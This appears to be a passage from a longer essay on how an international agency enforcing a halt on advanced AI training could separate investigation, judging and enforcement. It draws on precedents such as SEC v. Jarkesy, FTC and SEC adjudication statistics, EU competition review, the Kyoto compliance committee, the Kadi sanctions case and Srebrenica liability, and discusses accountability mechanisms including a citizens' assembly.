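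Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946 in response to what the U.S. Supreme Court later called "many expressed concerns for fairness and regularity" in government agencies. Under the Act, employees who investigate or prosecute a case may not help decide it or supervise the judge who does. Agencies can remove these judges only if a separate board finds good cause. The Justice Department said in 2025 that it would no longer defend the judges' layers of protection against removal, so these safeguards may not last even though they are written into law.

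The Act makes an exception for the heads of an agency, who can approve an accusation and later decide the appeal.

The Supreme Court accepted an even closer combination in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical board had investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions, and planned to hold a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. Larkin objected that the board would be judging its own investigation. The justices unanimously ruled against him, presuming that officials were honest and pointing out that a judge can approve an arrest warrant and later preside at the trial. Someone who challenges a body that both investigates and judges has to show a more specific risk of bias, such as a member with a financial interest in the result.

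In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court restricted one use of combined powers. The SEC had fined a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Court held, six to three, that defendants facing such fines were entitled to a jury because the charge resembled a common-law claim for fraud. It did not find that the SEC's judges were biased.

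In March 2026, a federal appeals court whose rulings bind only three states extended this reasoning to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The opinion, *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission* (Jones, 2026), considered an order against a software company for deceptive advertising, which the FTC had issued after a hearing before its own judge. According to Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026), the court held that such claims also resemble fraud and belong in a federal court.

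This would affect a national agency, such as the Department of Artificial Intelligence in Sanders's bill, but would not bind an international one. In 1977, the Supreme Court allowed in-house fines for breaches of new workplace safety rules, and it did not overrule that decision in *Jarkesy*. A limit on training computation is also a new kind of rule, so the department could probably judge ordinary violations itself. It might have to go to court to fine a company for defrauding its inspectors.

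Congress has sometimes separated prosecuting from judging more strongly. Higgins's *Labor Czars-Commissars-Keeping Women in the Kitchen* describes how the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 divided the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. The Act created an independent general counsel to prosecute cases and left the board to judge them. For workplace safety, Congress went further in 1970, creating a separate commission to hear challenges to the Labor Department's penalties. That commission lost its quorum in April 2023 and had no members two years later. An in-house tribunal can also run out of judges, but an agency that needs rulings to do its work has more reason to keep the posts filled.

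### The FTC's record

The FTC is a useful test because its commissioners both bring cases and judge them. They vote to bring a case if they have "reason to believe" that someone broke the law. An in-house judge then holds a trial, but the commissioners can decide every question again on appeal.

Wright (2013) reported in *The Need for Limits on Agency Discretion* that the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) commissioners had sided with their own staff in every appeal for nearly 20 years, while antitrust plaintiffs who appealed from ordinary trial courts won about half the time. Wright, himself a commissioner, considered whether the FTC might choose better cases than private plaintiffs do, or whether its procedure might favour its own side. He doubted that better cases explained the difference, because appeals courts had reversed 20% of the commission's decisions, compared with 5% of trial courts'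 decisions.

Ohlhausen, another commissioner, counted 145 cases decided over a longer period, from January 1977 to July 2016. The commission ruled on liability in 143 of them and dismissed 41, or 29%. It dismissed only 23, or 16%, because the accusation failed on its merits, and dismissed others for reasons such as a change in the law or new facts. The commission dismissed 40% of its antitrust cases but only 9% of its consumer protection cases.

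The recent record was much closer to Wright's description. In the last ten years of the study, the commission found a violation in 11 of 12 cases, and dismissed the other after a change in state law. But 11 cases are too few to show much. Even if the commissioners had still been rejecting 16% of cases on their merits, the chance of 11 violations in a row would have been about 15% (0.84¹¹).

Ohlhausen thought the FTC had learned to pick stronger cases. Appeals courts upheld half of its findings of liability from 1987 to 1996, two thirds in the following decade, and all of those that companies appealed from 2007 to 2016. This weakens Wright's argument about reversals. However, the courts defer to the commission on the facts, so a company can lose its appeal even if the judges would have weighed the evidence differently.

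Turnover among the commissioners allowed a more direct test of whether people tend to confirm their own accusations. In 72% of the cases, those who had voted to accuse the company no longer formed a majority when the commission decided the case. If people do tend to confirm their own accusations, these commissions should have dismissed more cases than the others. They dismissed 27%, while commissions with the same majority dismissed 33%, partly because some cases collapsed soon after they began, before anyone had left.

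The result is some evidence that bringing a case doesn't bias the commissioners who decide it. It is little help in judging whether belonging to the agency biases them, because the new commissioners had the same staff, budget and mission as the old ones. There were also few newcomers to compare in the last decade of the study, when the same majority both brought and decided 90% of cases.

### The SEC's two courts

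The SEC could bring cases before its own judges or in federal court, so critics compared its results in each. Before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it could seek fines before its own judges only from registered firms and people. The act let it seek them from anyone. Between October 2013 and January 2014, the SEC lost at trial against nine of 14 defendants. Around the same time, its head of enforcement announced that it would send more cases to its own judges.

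The Wall Street Journal found that the SEC won against 86% of defendants before its own judges from October 2010 to September 2015, and against 70% in federal court, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The newspaper also found that the SEC's commissioners decided 95% of appeals in the agency's favour, according to JD Supra's *The SEC Justifies its Home Court Advantage*. The SEC replied that most of its complicated insider trading cases went to federal court.

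This gap could arise without any bias if the two venues hear different mixes of cases. Suppose a halt agency's tribunal and an outside court both convict 95% of owners accused of hiding chips, which inspectors can count, and 60% of owners accused of training too large a model, which is harder to prove. If the agency brings 100 hidden-chip cases to its own tribunal and 50 cases of each kind to the court, it will win 95% of its cases in-house and 77.5% outside, even though both venues' judges treat similar cases alike.

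Velikonja (2017), in *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased*, found that something like this had happened. She collected the SEC's actions against 10,967 defendants in fiscal years 2007 to 2015 and compared those that a judge or jury had decided. The gap almost disappeared when she included cases that judges had decided without a full trial, which the newspaper had left out.

| Type of case | SEC wins in federal court | SEC wins in-house |
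|---|---|---|
| Company accounts and disclosure | 35 of 51 (69%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| Brokers | 23 of 24 (96%) | 53 of 60 (88%) |
| Investment advisers | 54 of 57 (95%) | 47 of 52 (90%) |
| Sales of securities | 246 of 258 (95%) | 21 of 21 (100%) |
| All cases, including other types | 452 of 515 (88%) | 150 of 167 (90%) |

The SEC lost more than 40% of the insider trading cases that defendants fought to the end, almost all of which it brought in federal court. After controlling for the type of case, the type of defendant and any related criminal case, Velikonja found no statistically significant difference between in-house and federal judges. Zaring read five years of the in-house judges' opinions for *An Empirical Study of the Record of the SEC's ALJs* and also concluded that the judges were unbiased.

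As Velikonja pointed out, equal success rates don't prove that the judges were fair. If the SEC sent its weakest cases to its own judges, winning just as often would suggest that they favoured it. If it sent its strongest cases there, the same figures could mean that its judges were unusually strict. Nobody outside the SEC can see how strong its staff thought each case was.

Verdicts also leave out most defendants, because about three quarters of the SEC's cases ended in a settlement. In *Legal Outcomes and Home-Court Advantage*, Helland and Vojta (2023) used the text of cases to estimate which ones the 2010 law was likely to affect, then compared those with the rest before and after the change. The SEC's access to in-house judges made defendants 30 percentage points more likely to settle. It also made them 24 points less likely to pay a monetary penalty and 36 points more likely to receive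 a non-monetary one. Defendants may have settled because they expected to lose, or because the SEC offered them milder terms.

A halt agency would have even more influence over settlements if it could keep a data centre switched off until the owner agreed to its terms. An innocent cloud provider might admit to a minor violation to avoid losing its customers. The public would not learn of such settlements if the agency published only its tribunal's verdicts.

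### Europe's hearing officers and courts

The European Commission investigates companies suspected of breaking competition law, decides whether they broke it and can fine them up to 10% of their annual worldwide turnover. Its competition department has separate directorates for different industries and another for cartels, according to the European Commission (2021). But the directorates divide the work by subject, and the officials who investigate a case usually also draft the decision.

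Hearing officers, who work outside the competition department, provide one internal check. They settle disputes over access to the evidence, run the oral hearing and report on whether the procedure was fair. They don't decide whether the company is guilty, so a hearing officer could make sure the cold store's owner saw the satellite images but couldn't acquit the owner for lack of evidence.

The stronger check comes from outside the Commission. A company can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, which can examine both the law and the facts, and can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The European Court of Human Rights approved a similar Italian system in *Menarini* (2011) because a court with full powers could review the fine. Wils concludes in *The Compatibility with Fundamental Rights of the EU Antitrust Enforcement System* that European human rights law gives no grounds for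 abandoning the Commission's combined role. Wils worked for the Commission, but the conclusion follows fairly directly from *Menarini*.

Court review can also improve an agency's own work. In 2002 the EU's judges overturned three of the Commission's decisions to block mergers. The Commission then appointed a chief economist and began using panels of officials from outside the case team to challenge its draft decisions. A halt agency could have similar panels from the start, but their members would probably try harder if they expected a court to find the mistakes they missed.

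The weakness of full review is that it is slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the General Court did not annul the fine until 2022. A company can survive a long dispute over a fine, particularly if it gets the money back, but a small laboratory that had to stay closed for 13 years would go out of business long before it won its case.

### Help and punishment under the Kyoto Protocol

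The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty adopted in 1997, divided its compliance committee for a different purpose, to separate help from punishment. The committee had a facilitative branch to help countries meet their commitments and an enforcement branch to penalise some of those that did not. A government struggling to measure its emissions could ask for technical help without applying to the people who might punish it.

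Röben (2008), in *The Enforcement Authority of International Institutions*, describes how the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch handled complaints. The branch had three weeks for a preliminary check that a complaint was supported by enough evidence and was not trivial. It could then use reports from independent expert teams, and the accused country had a right to be heard. If the branch found a violation, it could bar the country from emissions trading or tighten its next target without its consent.

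A country could appeal to the meeting of all the parties, but only on the ground that the procedure had been unfair. The penalty stayed in force during the appeal, and overturning it took three quarters of the votes. These rules made it hard for a guilty government's allies to overturn its penalty, but they left no remedy for a country that had been wrongly judged after a fair hearing.

The branch used its powers in 2008, when it suspended Greece from emissions trading over the quality of its emissions records. It restored Greece's rights about seven months later, after the records improved. Canada left the treaty in 2012, before the branch could penalise it for missing its target.

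The separation between helping and punishing was incomplete. According to Röben, the enforcement branch could consider reports from the facilitative branch, so a government that admitted a problem to one might have supplied evidence to the other. A halt agency would also have to decide whether its advice office could pass reports to its prosecutors. A university that discovered it had one advanced chip too many would be more likely to report it if the office couldn't pass the report on. But a ban on sharing reports would need an exception for serious danger. Otherwise, the cold store's owner could ask the advice office for help and prevent inspectors from using what the office learned.

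### What a halt agency could build in

MIRI's agency draft does little to separate powers over AI research. A single research division would define which research is restricted, decide what to ban outright, answer questions about the boundary and develop methods for detecting violations. If the agency takes too long to review a proposed training run, the government that reported the run could appeal to the agency's head or to the Executive Council, which would also judge disputes. The draft gives developers no such right, and it mentions no appeal to an outside body.

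The agency could adopt several of the American and European safeguards without creating another institution:

- Inspectors would have no part in deciding their own cases, and anything they told the judges would go into a file that the owner could read.
- Judges would serve one long term at a fixed salary, and a lottery would assign their cases.
- Officials who approved a charge could not hear the appeal, which would close the gap that US law leaves for agency heads.
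- Reviewers from outside the case team would argue for the owner before the agency brought a charge.

Separate staff and a lottery for cases cost little and should not slow the agency down. Fixed terms also cost little, but they protect judges only if the agency's leaders can't punish them in other ways. Nou (2019), in *Dismissing Decisional Independence Suits*, notes that US courts tend to dismiss complaints by in-house judges about interference from their own agencies. She approves, because she considers these disputes management questions that involve political tradeoffs. But at a halt agency, a judge like McEwen would need someone outside to complain to. An international staff tribunal like the one that heard José Bustani's case could take this role.

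Some protections need a separate institution because the agency's leaders would otherwise control them. If the leaders set the tribunal's budget, they can leave it without engineers to check the inspectors' claims. If they appoint all its judges, they can replace the independent ones as they retire. An internal tribunal also can't credibly decide whether the agency itself has broken its rules. An outside appeal court with its own budget and technical staff would address these problems, and it would need far fewer people than a court that heard every case from the beginning.

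The outside court could also provide better evidence of bias than anyone has about the SEC. A lottery could send some of the agency's routine cases to its own tribunal and others directly to the court. The two groups would be similar on average, so the agency could not skew the comparison by choosing where to bring its strongest cases. If the court convicted 80% of owners and the tribunal 90%, researchers would need about 200 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a halt produced only a few cases a year, collecting that many would take decades. Researchers could get an answer sooner by giving both sets of judges copies of the same old files, with the names and verdicts removed.

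Another safeguard would take the choice of judge away from the agency. *Fair or Foul*, a 2016 article by Joseph Grundfest, examines legislation that would allow SEC cases to move from in-house judges to federal court. Under a similar rule, the cold store's owner could ask the outside court to take over a case that raised a new legal question or could lead to permanent closure. The power would stay off in the meantime so that the owner couldn't use the request to gain time.

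### An appeal after the power goes off

Outside review that comes after the agency acts need not slow its first response. Under a 1977 US law, for example, a mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order everyone out of the affected part of the mine. The mine's operator can then challenge the order before a commission independent of the inspectors, but the miners stay out unless the order is lifted.

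At the cold store, a duty officer could cut the power and record the reasons. Within a day, an agency judge who had not taken part in the investigation would check whether the evidence met the standard for a short closure. The outside court would hear the owner within ten days and consider the evidence afresh. As under the Kyoto Protocol, an appeal would not suspend the order.

The agency should need stronger evidence the longer the closure lasts. If a missed violation would do 100 units of harm, and closing an innocent site does one unit every ten days, then by the earlier formula a 1% chance of a violation justifies a ten-day closure. A 100-day closure requires about 9%, and a year about 27%. A weak tip could therefore be enough for the duty officer but not for the court. In practice the harm may not grow so steadily, since a hospital that rents computing power from the site could suffer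 most in the first hour.

An innocent owner who wins the appeal should be able to restart, but a violator who wins by mistake should not be able to finish the training run immediately. Inspectors could encrypt the saved progress and give the court part of the key, so that neither the owner nor the agency could use the model without the court's permission. If the evidence was too weak to justify a long closure, the court could let the building reopen but keep the disputed model locked while engineers examined it. The delay would still harm an owner who needed the model for lawful work, and the court would have to weigh that harm separately.

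## Who answers for a wrong decision?

A court can let the owner of a wrongly shut building restart, but someone still has to answer for the shutdown. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can question and judge it. The actor may then face consequences such as a fine, dismissal or bad publicity, which someone other than the forum may impose. An ombudsman, for example, can expose waste and leave the punishment to parliament.

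This definition is narrower than everyday usage. An agency that publishes every inspection report is transparent, but it is accountable only if somebody can question the inspectors about their reports and act on a bad answer. Consulting people before a decision doesn't count as accountability, because the term covers only what the actor has already done.

One actor may also have to answer to several forums, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. After a raid on the cold store, governments might ask whether the inspectors moved fast enough, a court whether they had enough evidence, and auditors how much the raid cost. Waiting for better evidence would satisfy the court but frustrate the governments.

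### Who is entitled to an answer?

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane distinguished two models of who may hold the powerful to account across borders. Under delegation, that right belongs to those who entrusted them with power, and under participation, it belongs to those affected by that power. The World Bank, for instance, answers much more directly to the governments that fund it than to villagers who lose their homes to a dam it has financed.

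The delegation model creates a problem for a halt, because the first enforcer is the one that entrusted the recipient with power. If the first enforcer can take that power back whenever it dislikes a decision, it hasn't really given it up. If it can't, someone else has to supervise the recipient, most likely the governments that join the treaty.

Under the participation model, almost everyone has a claim, because a halt affects data centre owners, patients waiting for treatments that AI might find, and anyone whom a superintelligence might kill. They can't all vote on the cold store. Grant and Keohane thought the world had no public organised well enough to do what voters do in a democracy, so they listed seven other mechanisms: hierarchy within an organisation, supervision by its members, control of its money, courts, markets, the judgement of peers, and public reputation.

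Market pressure would do little to hold a halt agency accountable, because people who disliked its decisions couldn't switch to a competitor. Control over money and appointments does work, as when the United States led the effort to remove José Bustani as head of the OPCW in 2002, but mainly rich governments have that control. A halt agency could therefore be strictly accountable to a few governments and hardly at all to anyone else.

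### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for any one of them. As Bovens adds, the people who write a rule have often left before anyone discovers that it doesn't work.

If the work of enforcing a halt is divided, the people who contribute to a decision belong to different institutions. Suppose the building really had held frozen fish, and acting against it was a mistake. The inspectors could truthfully say that they had only reported heat and heavy power use, the judges that they had relied on the inspectors' file, and the enforcement office that it had obeyed the court.

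Sharing the blame can also make each body less careful. Suppose closing a site without a thorough survey leads to an average of $3 million in compensation, and a $1.5 million survey would prevent the mistakes. A single authority that had to compensate the owners would pay for the survey. If three bodies split the compensation equally, each would save an average of only $1 million from the survey, so none would pay for it alone. Charging the full compensation to the body that should have ordered the survey would solve this, provided the treaty specified whose job it was. Specifying this is easier under functional division than under parallel authority, where any of several agencies could have ordered the survey.

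Elections provide some evidence that shared control protects officeholders. G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten compared 102 elections in 19 industrialised democracies between 1969 and 1988. The economy affected the governing parties' vote much more where those parties clearly controlled policy than where coalition partners, a second chamber or opposition committee chairs shared control. This fits Hamilton's complaint that shared power hides who is to blame. But governments supervising a halt would have staff and access to records, so they should find it easier than voters do to trace a decision to whoever made it.

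Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with many hands. It can hold responsible the whole organisation, its head, every member, or each person according to their contribution. If an agency wrongly closed the cold store, the agency as a whole might compensate the owner, while its head answered to the member governments and a prosecutor charged the inspector who had forged a photograph. Punishing every member seems fair only in a small group that decides together, such as a cabinet. Three separate institutions have no common head to summon, but for each case they could name one official who had to follow it from the first tip to the final order and explain the result.

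### Rivals who expose each other

Separate institutions can also reveal mistakes that a single one would hide. If the inspectors had left the former employee's doubts out of their file, a court with its own reputation to protect would have had a reason to disclose the omission.

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, found that separation of powers prevents abuse only when the executive and the legislature have conflicting interests and must both agree on policy. In their companion paper, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), they warn that separation can leave voters worse off if it creates a "common pool" problem. Von Hagen (2005), in *Political Economy of Fiscal Institutions*, explains this problem using public spending. When politicians pay for local projects from a national tax fund, their own voters get the benefits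 but bear only part of the cost. The politicians therefore spend too much, and the excess grows with the number of politicians drawing on the fund.

A simplified example shows why the two bodies have to agree. Suppose officials enforcing a halt could steal from a $100 million fund, dismissal is the only punishment, and running a single authority is worth $40 million to its head in pay and status. A head who steals the whole fund gains $100 million but loses the post. To make keeping the post equally attractive, the members would have to tolerate $60 million of theft.

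Now suppose two heads share the work. Each has a post worth $20 million and can draw on the fund without the other's consent. If the members tolerate $40 million of theft by each, a head who stays within that limit has $60 million, including the value of the post. A head who takes everything the other leaves also gets $60 million. The members therefore have to tolerate $80 million of theft in total, more than under the single authority.

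The result changes if one head sets the total budget but can't receive any of it, the other decides how to spend it, and both must agree. The head who sets the total gains nothing from theft and could lose a good post, so they will approve only what the work requires. But the two could still make a secret deal. If the spender offered the other head $30 million of a stolen $100 million, both would be richer than if they had kept their posts. The protection works only while the two heads remain rivals, and it disappears if the same government controls both.

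Bodies enforcing a halt would share limited resources besides money. MIRI's agency draft, for example, sets a yearly quota of challenge inspections. If three bodies could each order inspections without consulting the others, they might use up the quota on weak tips and have none left for the cold store, and each could then blame the other two.

Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) argue in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* that limiting what officials can take for themselves makes them cheaper to bribe, because an official who already has plenty of money needs a larger bribe. This could explain why voters sometimes support stronger leaders. Constitutions that strengthened the president won 72% of the vote in Venezuela, 64% in Ecuador and 61% in Bolivia. Supporters spoke of breaking the hold of a rich elite, although the presidents' speeches never mentioned the price of a bribe.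 If the public came to believe that the AI industry had bribed the court responsible for a halt, it might also want to give the court's power to one leader.

### Asking first or acting alone

If two bodies have to approve every shutdown, deadlock becomes more likely. Nzelibe and Stephenson (2010), in *Complementary Constraints*, suggest a compromise in which the main decision-maker may ask for approval but doesn't have to.

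The model starts with a president who can attack another country without anyone's consent. The president knows the chance of success, which voters think is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Voters also think there is a 25% chance that a pro-war group controls the president. They gain 1 unit from a successful attack, nothing from a failed one and 0.5 from no attack, so they want an attack only if it has more than a 50% chance of success. They can't observe that chance or the president's loyalties, but they see the result.

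The voters do best to re-elect the president after every successful attack, never after a failed one, and 60% of the time if there is no attack. An honest president then attacks when the chance of success exceeds 55%, and a captured one when it exceeds 35%. The voters get an attack they wouldn't have wanted in about 4% of cases and miss one they would have wanted in another 4%. If they always re-elected the president, they would get an unwanted attack in 10% of cases and never miss one they wanted.

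Adding a legislature lets voters do better. The legislature blocks some bad attacks, so voters don't need to punish failure as harshly, and an honest president has less reason to avoid a justified risk. Making the legislature's approval optional is better still, since voters can then respond differently to a president who failed with its approval and one who failed without it.

Under a halt, the duty officer could cut the cold store's power at once or ask a judge first. If the building turned out not to be violating the halt, an officer who had acted alone would have more to explain. Nzelibe and Stephenson argue that seeking another institution's approval can be a sign that accountability is working, even if it looks like a way to spread the blame. They accept that people lose track of who did what when too many institutions take part, but conjecture that two or three are manageable, at least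 on issues that attract a lot of attention.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

This strategy requires someone to find out how the decision turned out, which is much harder for a missed violation than for a wrongful shutdown.

Suppose the duty officer will be dismissed for either mistake, but only if someone discovers it. People always discover a wrongful shutdown, and they discover a missed violation with probability *d*. If *p* is the probability that the site is in violation, an officer who cares only about keeping the job will act when *pd* > 1 − *p*, or

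*p* > 1 / (1 + *d*).

If *d* is 10%, the officer will wait until a violation is about 91% likely, even though a 1% chance could justify a short power cut. Raising *d* to 50%, through decoy clusters and audits of closed files, would lower the officer's threshold only to 67%. The members would also have to treat short, wrongful shutdowns leniently if the officer had followed the rules. Otherwise, holding the officer accountable would make missed violations more likely.

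The results of decisions about the limits are even harder to judge. In Gratton and Morelli's *Optimal Checks and Balances Under Policy Uncertainty* (2021), voters may not learn before the next election whether a reform was good. Politicians want to look competent, so an incompetent one will propose a bad reform and hope nobody finds out in time. Giving a second politician a veto stops some bad reforms and some good ones. Gratton and Morelli conclude that the veto is always worth having where results are hard to judge and accountability is weak.

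Their result supports requiring wide agreement before anyone raises the training limit, because the harm from doing so might take years to appear. It is less useful at the cold store, where a veto would leave the servers running.

### Kadi and the sanctions list

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to a list of people it associated with al-Qaida. UN members had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so through a regulation. Kadi had not received a hearing or seen the evidence, and no court could review the committee's decision.

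He challenged the EU regulation instead. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because the EU had violated his rights to defend himself, to obtain effective review by a court and to own property. The judges said they were reviewing a European law, not the Security Council's decision. The EU then gave him a short summary of the accusations and kept his assets frozen. He sued again, won in 2010, and won the final appeal in 2013.

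The case meant that European governments' duties to the UN could conflict with the rulings of their own courts. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaida list. From 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone took effect after 60 days unless the committee agreed unanimously to keep the name or a member referred the case to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, 11 years after listing him.

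Kadi got a hearing because the Security Council had accused him but the EU had frozen his money, and he could challenge the EU in court. If the UN had been able to freeze his accounts directly, he would probably have had nobody to sue. The owner of the cold store would probably be in the same position if an international agency could switch it off remotely and had immunity in national courts. If national officials cut the power instead, the owner could challenge them under national law.

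The danger of national review is that a friendly judge in the host country could order the servers turned back on. A treaty could let national courts award compensation but allow only a common court to order a restart. The common court would have to work much faster than the one Kadi used.

### Srebrenica and the UN's immunity

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a Bosnian town the Security Council had declared a safe area, and killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. A Dutch battalion under UN command was stationed there. About 350 of the victims had taken refuge in its base before the Dutch soldiers made them leave.

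Relatives sued both the UN and the Netherlands. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the UN was immune. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that ruling the following year, even though the relatives could not sue the UN in any other court.

The Netherlands argued that the UN was responsible for the soldiers' conduct. In a 2013 case about three men whom the battalion had sent away from the base, the Dutch Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that the same conduct could be attributed to both the UN and the state. In 2019 it found the state liable for 10% of the losses of the 350 men's relatives. The 10% was the judges' estimate of the men's chance of surviving if the soldiers had let them stay, not a division of blame between the Netherlands and the UN. An appeal court had put that chance at 30%. The relatives received nothing for the battalion's earlier failures, because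 the Dutch courts attributed those to the UN alone.

Political accountability was also uneven. The Dutch cabinet resigned in April 2002 after a critical report on the Srebrenica massacre, though elections were only a month away. In 1999 the UN had published a report criticizing its own conduct, but no parliament could remove its leaders.

The Dutch courts could give a partial remedy because a state had supplied the soldiers. An international force with its own troops and the UN's immunity might have owed the relatives nothing. But shared responsibility is a poor substitute for an institution that compensates the people harmed by its own mistakes. It can also make governments reluctant to help, since a state that might be sued for cutting the cold store's power could leave the job to someone else.

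A halt treaty could avoid both problems by creating a claims commission funded by all members. In the earlier example, inspectors wrongly closed about 70 sites for ten days each, so compensation of $100,000 per site per day would cost about $70 million. The commission could pay the owners promptly and then recover the money from whichever body had been careless.

### Who could remove the recipient?

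Under MIRI's agency draft, member governments control the ISIA's leadership and budget, but they can't vote out the Executive Council's five permanent members, and no outside court can overrule the Council. Under the coalition draft, if the United States and China agreed on a bad decision, the other members could do little except protest or leave.

Countries that never joined would have even less influence, and could face a military strike without having had a vote on the limits. A non-member has no claim under the delegation model, because it never entrusted anyone with the power, but it does have one under the participation model. A treaty could recognise that claim by letting any affected state bring a case before the halt's court.

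Even members with the power to dismiss someone may not use it. Klabbers points out that members' control over an international organisation means little if they lose interest in watching it or if they support what it is doing. A majority that had agreed on the halt might be slow to investigate complaints from a country it already distrusted.

Legal authority might also not be enough to remove a recipient that had become too powerful. Rost argues that if people give authority to an AI system, identifiable human institutions must be able to overrule or dissolve the arrangement without needing abilities they lack. The same test is useful for a human agency. If its members had given it the only remote switches and the most capable AI system, they might vote to dissolve it but be unable to make it stop. To pass Rost's test, they would need their own means of shutting down the agency's computers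 and cutting off its funds.

### A citizens' assembly

The public has no formal role in either of MIRI's drafts. In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a global citizens' assembly that would give it one. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game theory problem taken from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each hunter would rather share the stag than catch a hare alone, but will chase a hare if they expect someone else to leave.

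In their view, companies and governments alike would accept a shared slowdown if they could trust their rivals, so both need reassurance more than coercion by a world power. Reassurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, which won't reassure a rival government. An assembly independent of both companies and governments might provide that reassurance.

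The argument depends heavily on the payoffs. If a shared slowdown is worth 4 to a government and a secret lead is worth 3, a government that trusts its rivals will slow down. If the lead is worth 5, it will cheat however much it trusts them. A credible witness can only report the violation, and someone else would have to stop it.

Governments might not accept the assembly's membership either. In a random sample of 1,000 people from around the world, about 175 would come from India, a similar number from China and only about 42 from the United States. That is fair to individuals, but the US government would be unlikely to let such a group decide when American companies could resume work. Members from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to vote against their own governments.

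Organisers might not have enough time to set up the assembly properly. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* would prefer meetings in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly, but concedes that this would take several years and that there may not be time. *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, also in Noema, suggests using chatbots to put the same questions to hundreds of millions of people in a week, and says that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to organise this. This would be faster, but companies that wanted the halt to end would then control the questions and the software that summarised the answers, which would destroy the independence that Landemore and Tang want.

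An assembly might be more useful before and after emergencies than during them. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits on emergency action in advance and later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. Members could decide beforehand how long an official might keep a hospital's computing supplier offline, then question the official afterwards. They wouldn't need to decide overnight whether the cold store held servers. Only the later review would make the assembly an accountability forum in Bovens's sense.

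Governments can ignore such a forum if its verdict doesn't require them to act. In 2020 a French citizens' convention on climate made 149 proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on without filtering. He rejected three immediately, and the government later weakened others. A halt treaty could require the Council to vote within 30 days on whether to dismiss an official the assembly found at fault. If the vote were public, each government would have to defend its choice at home.
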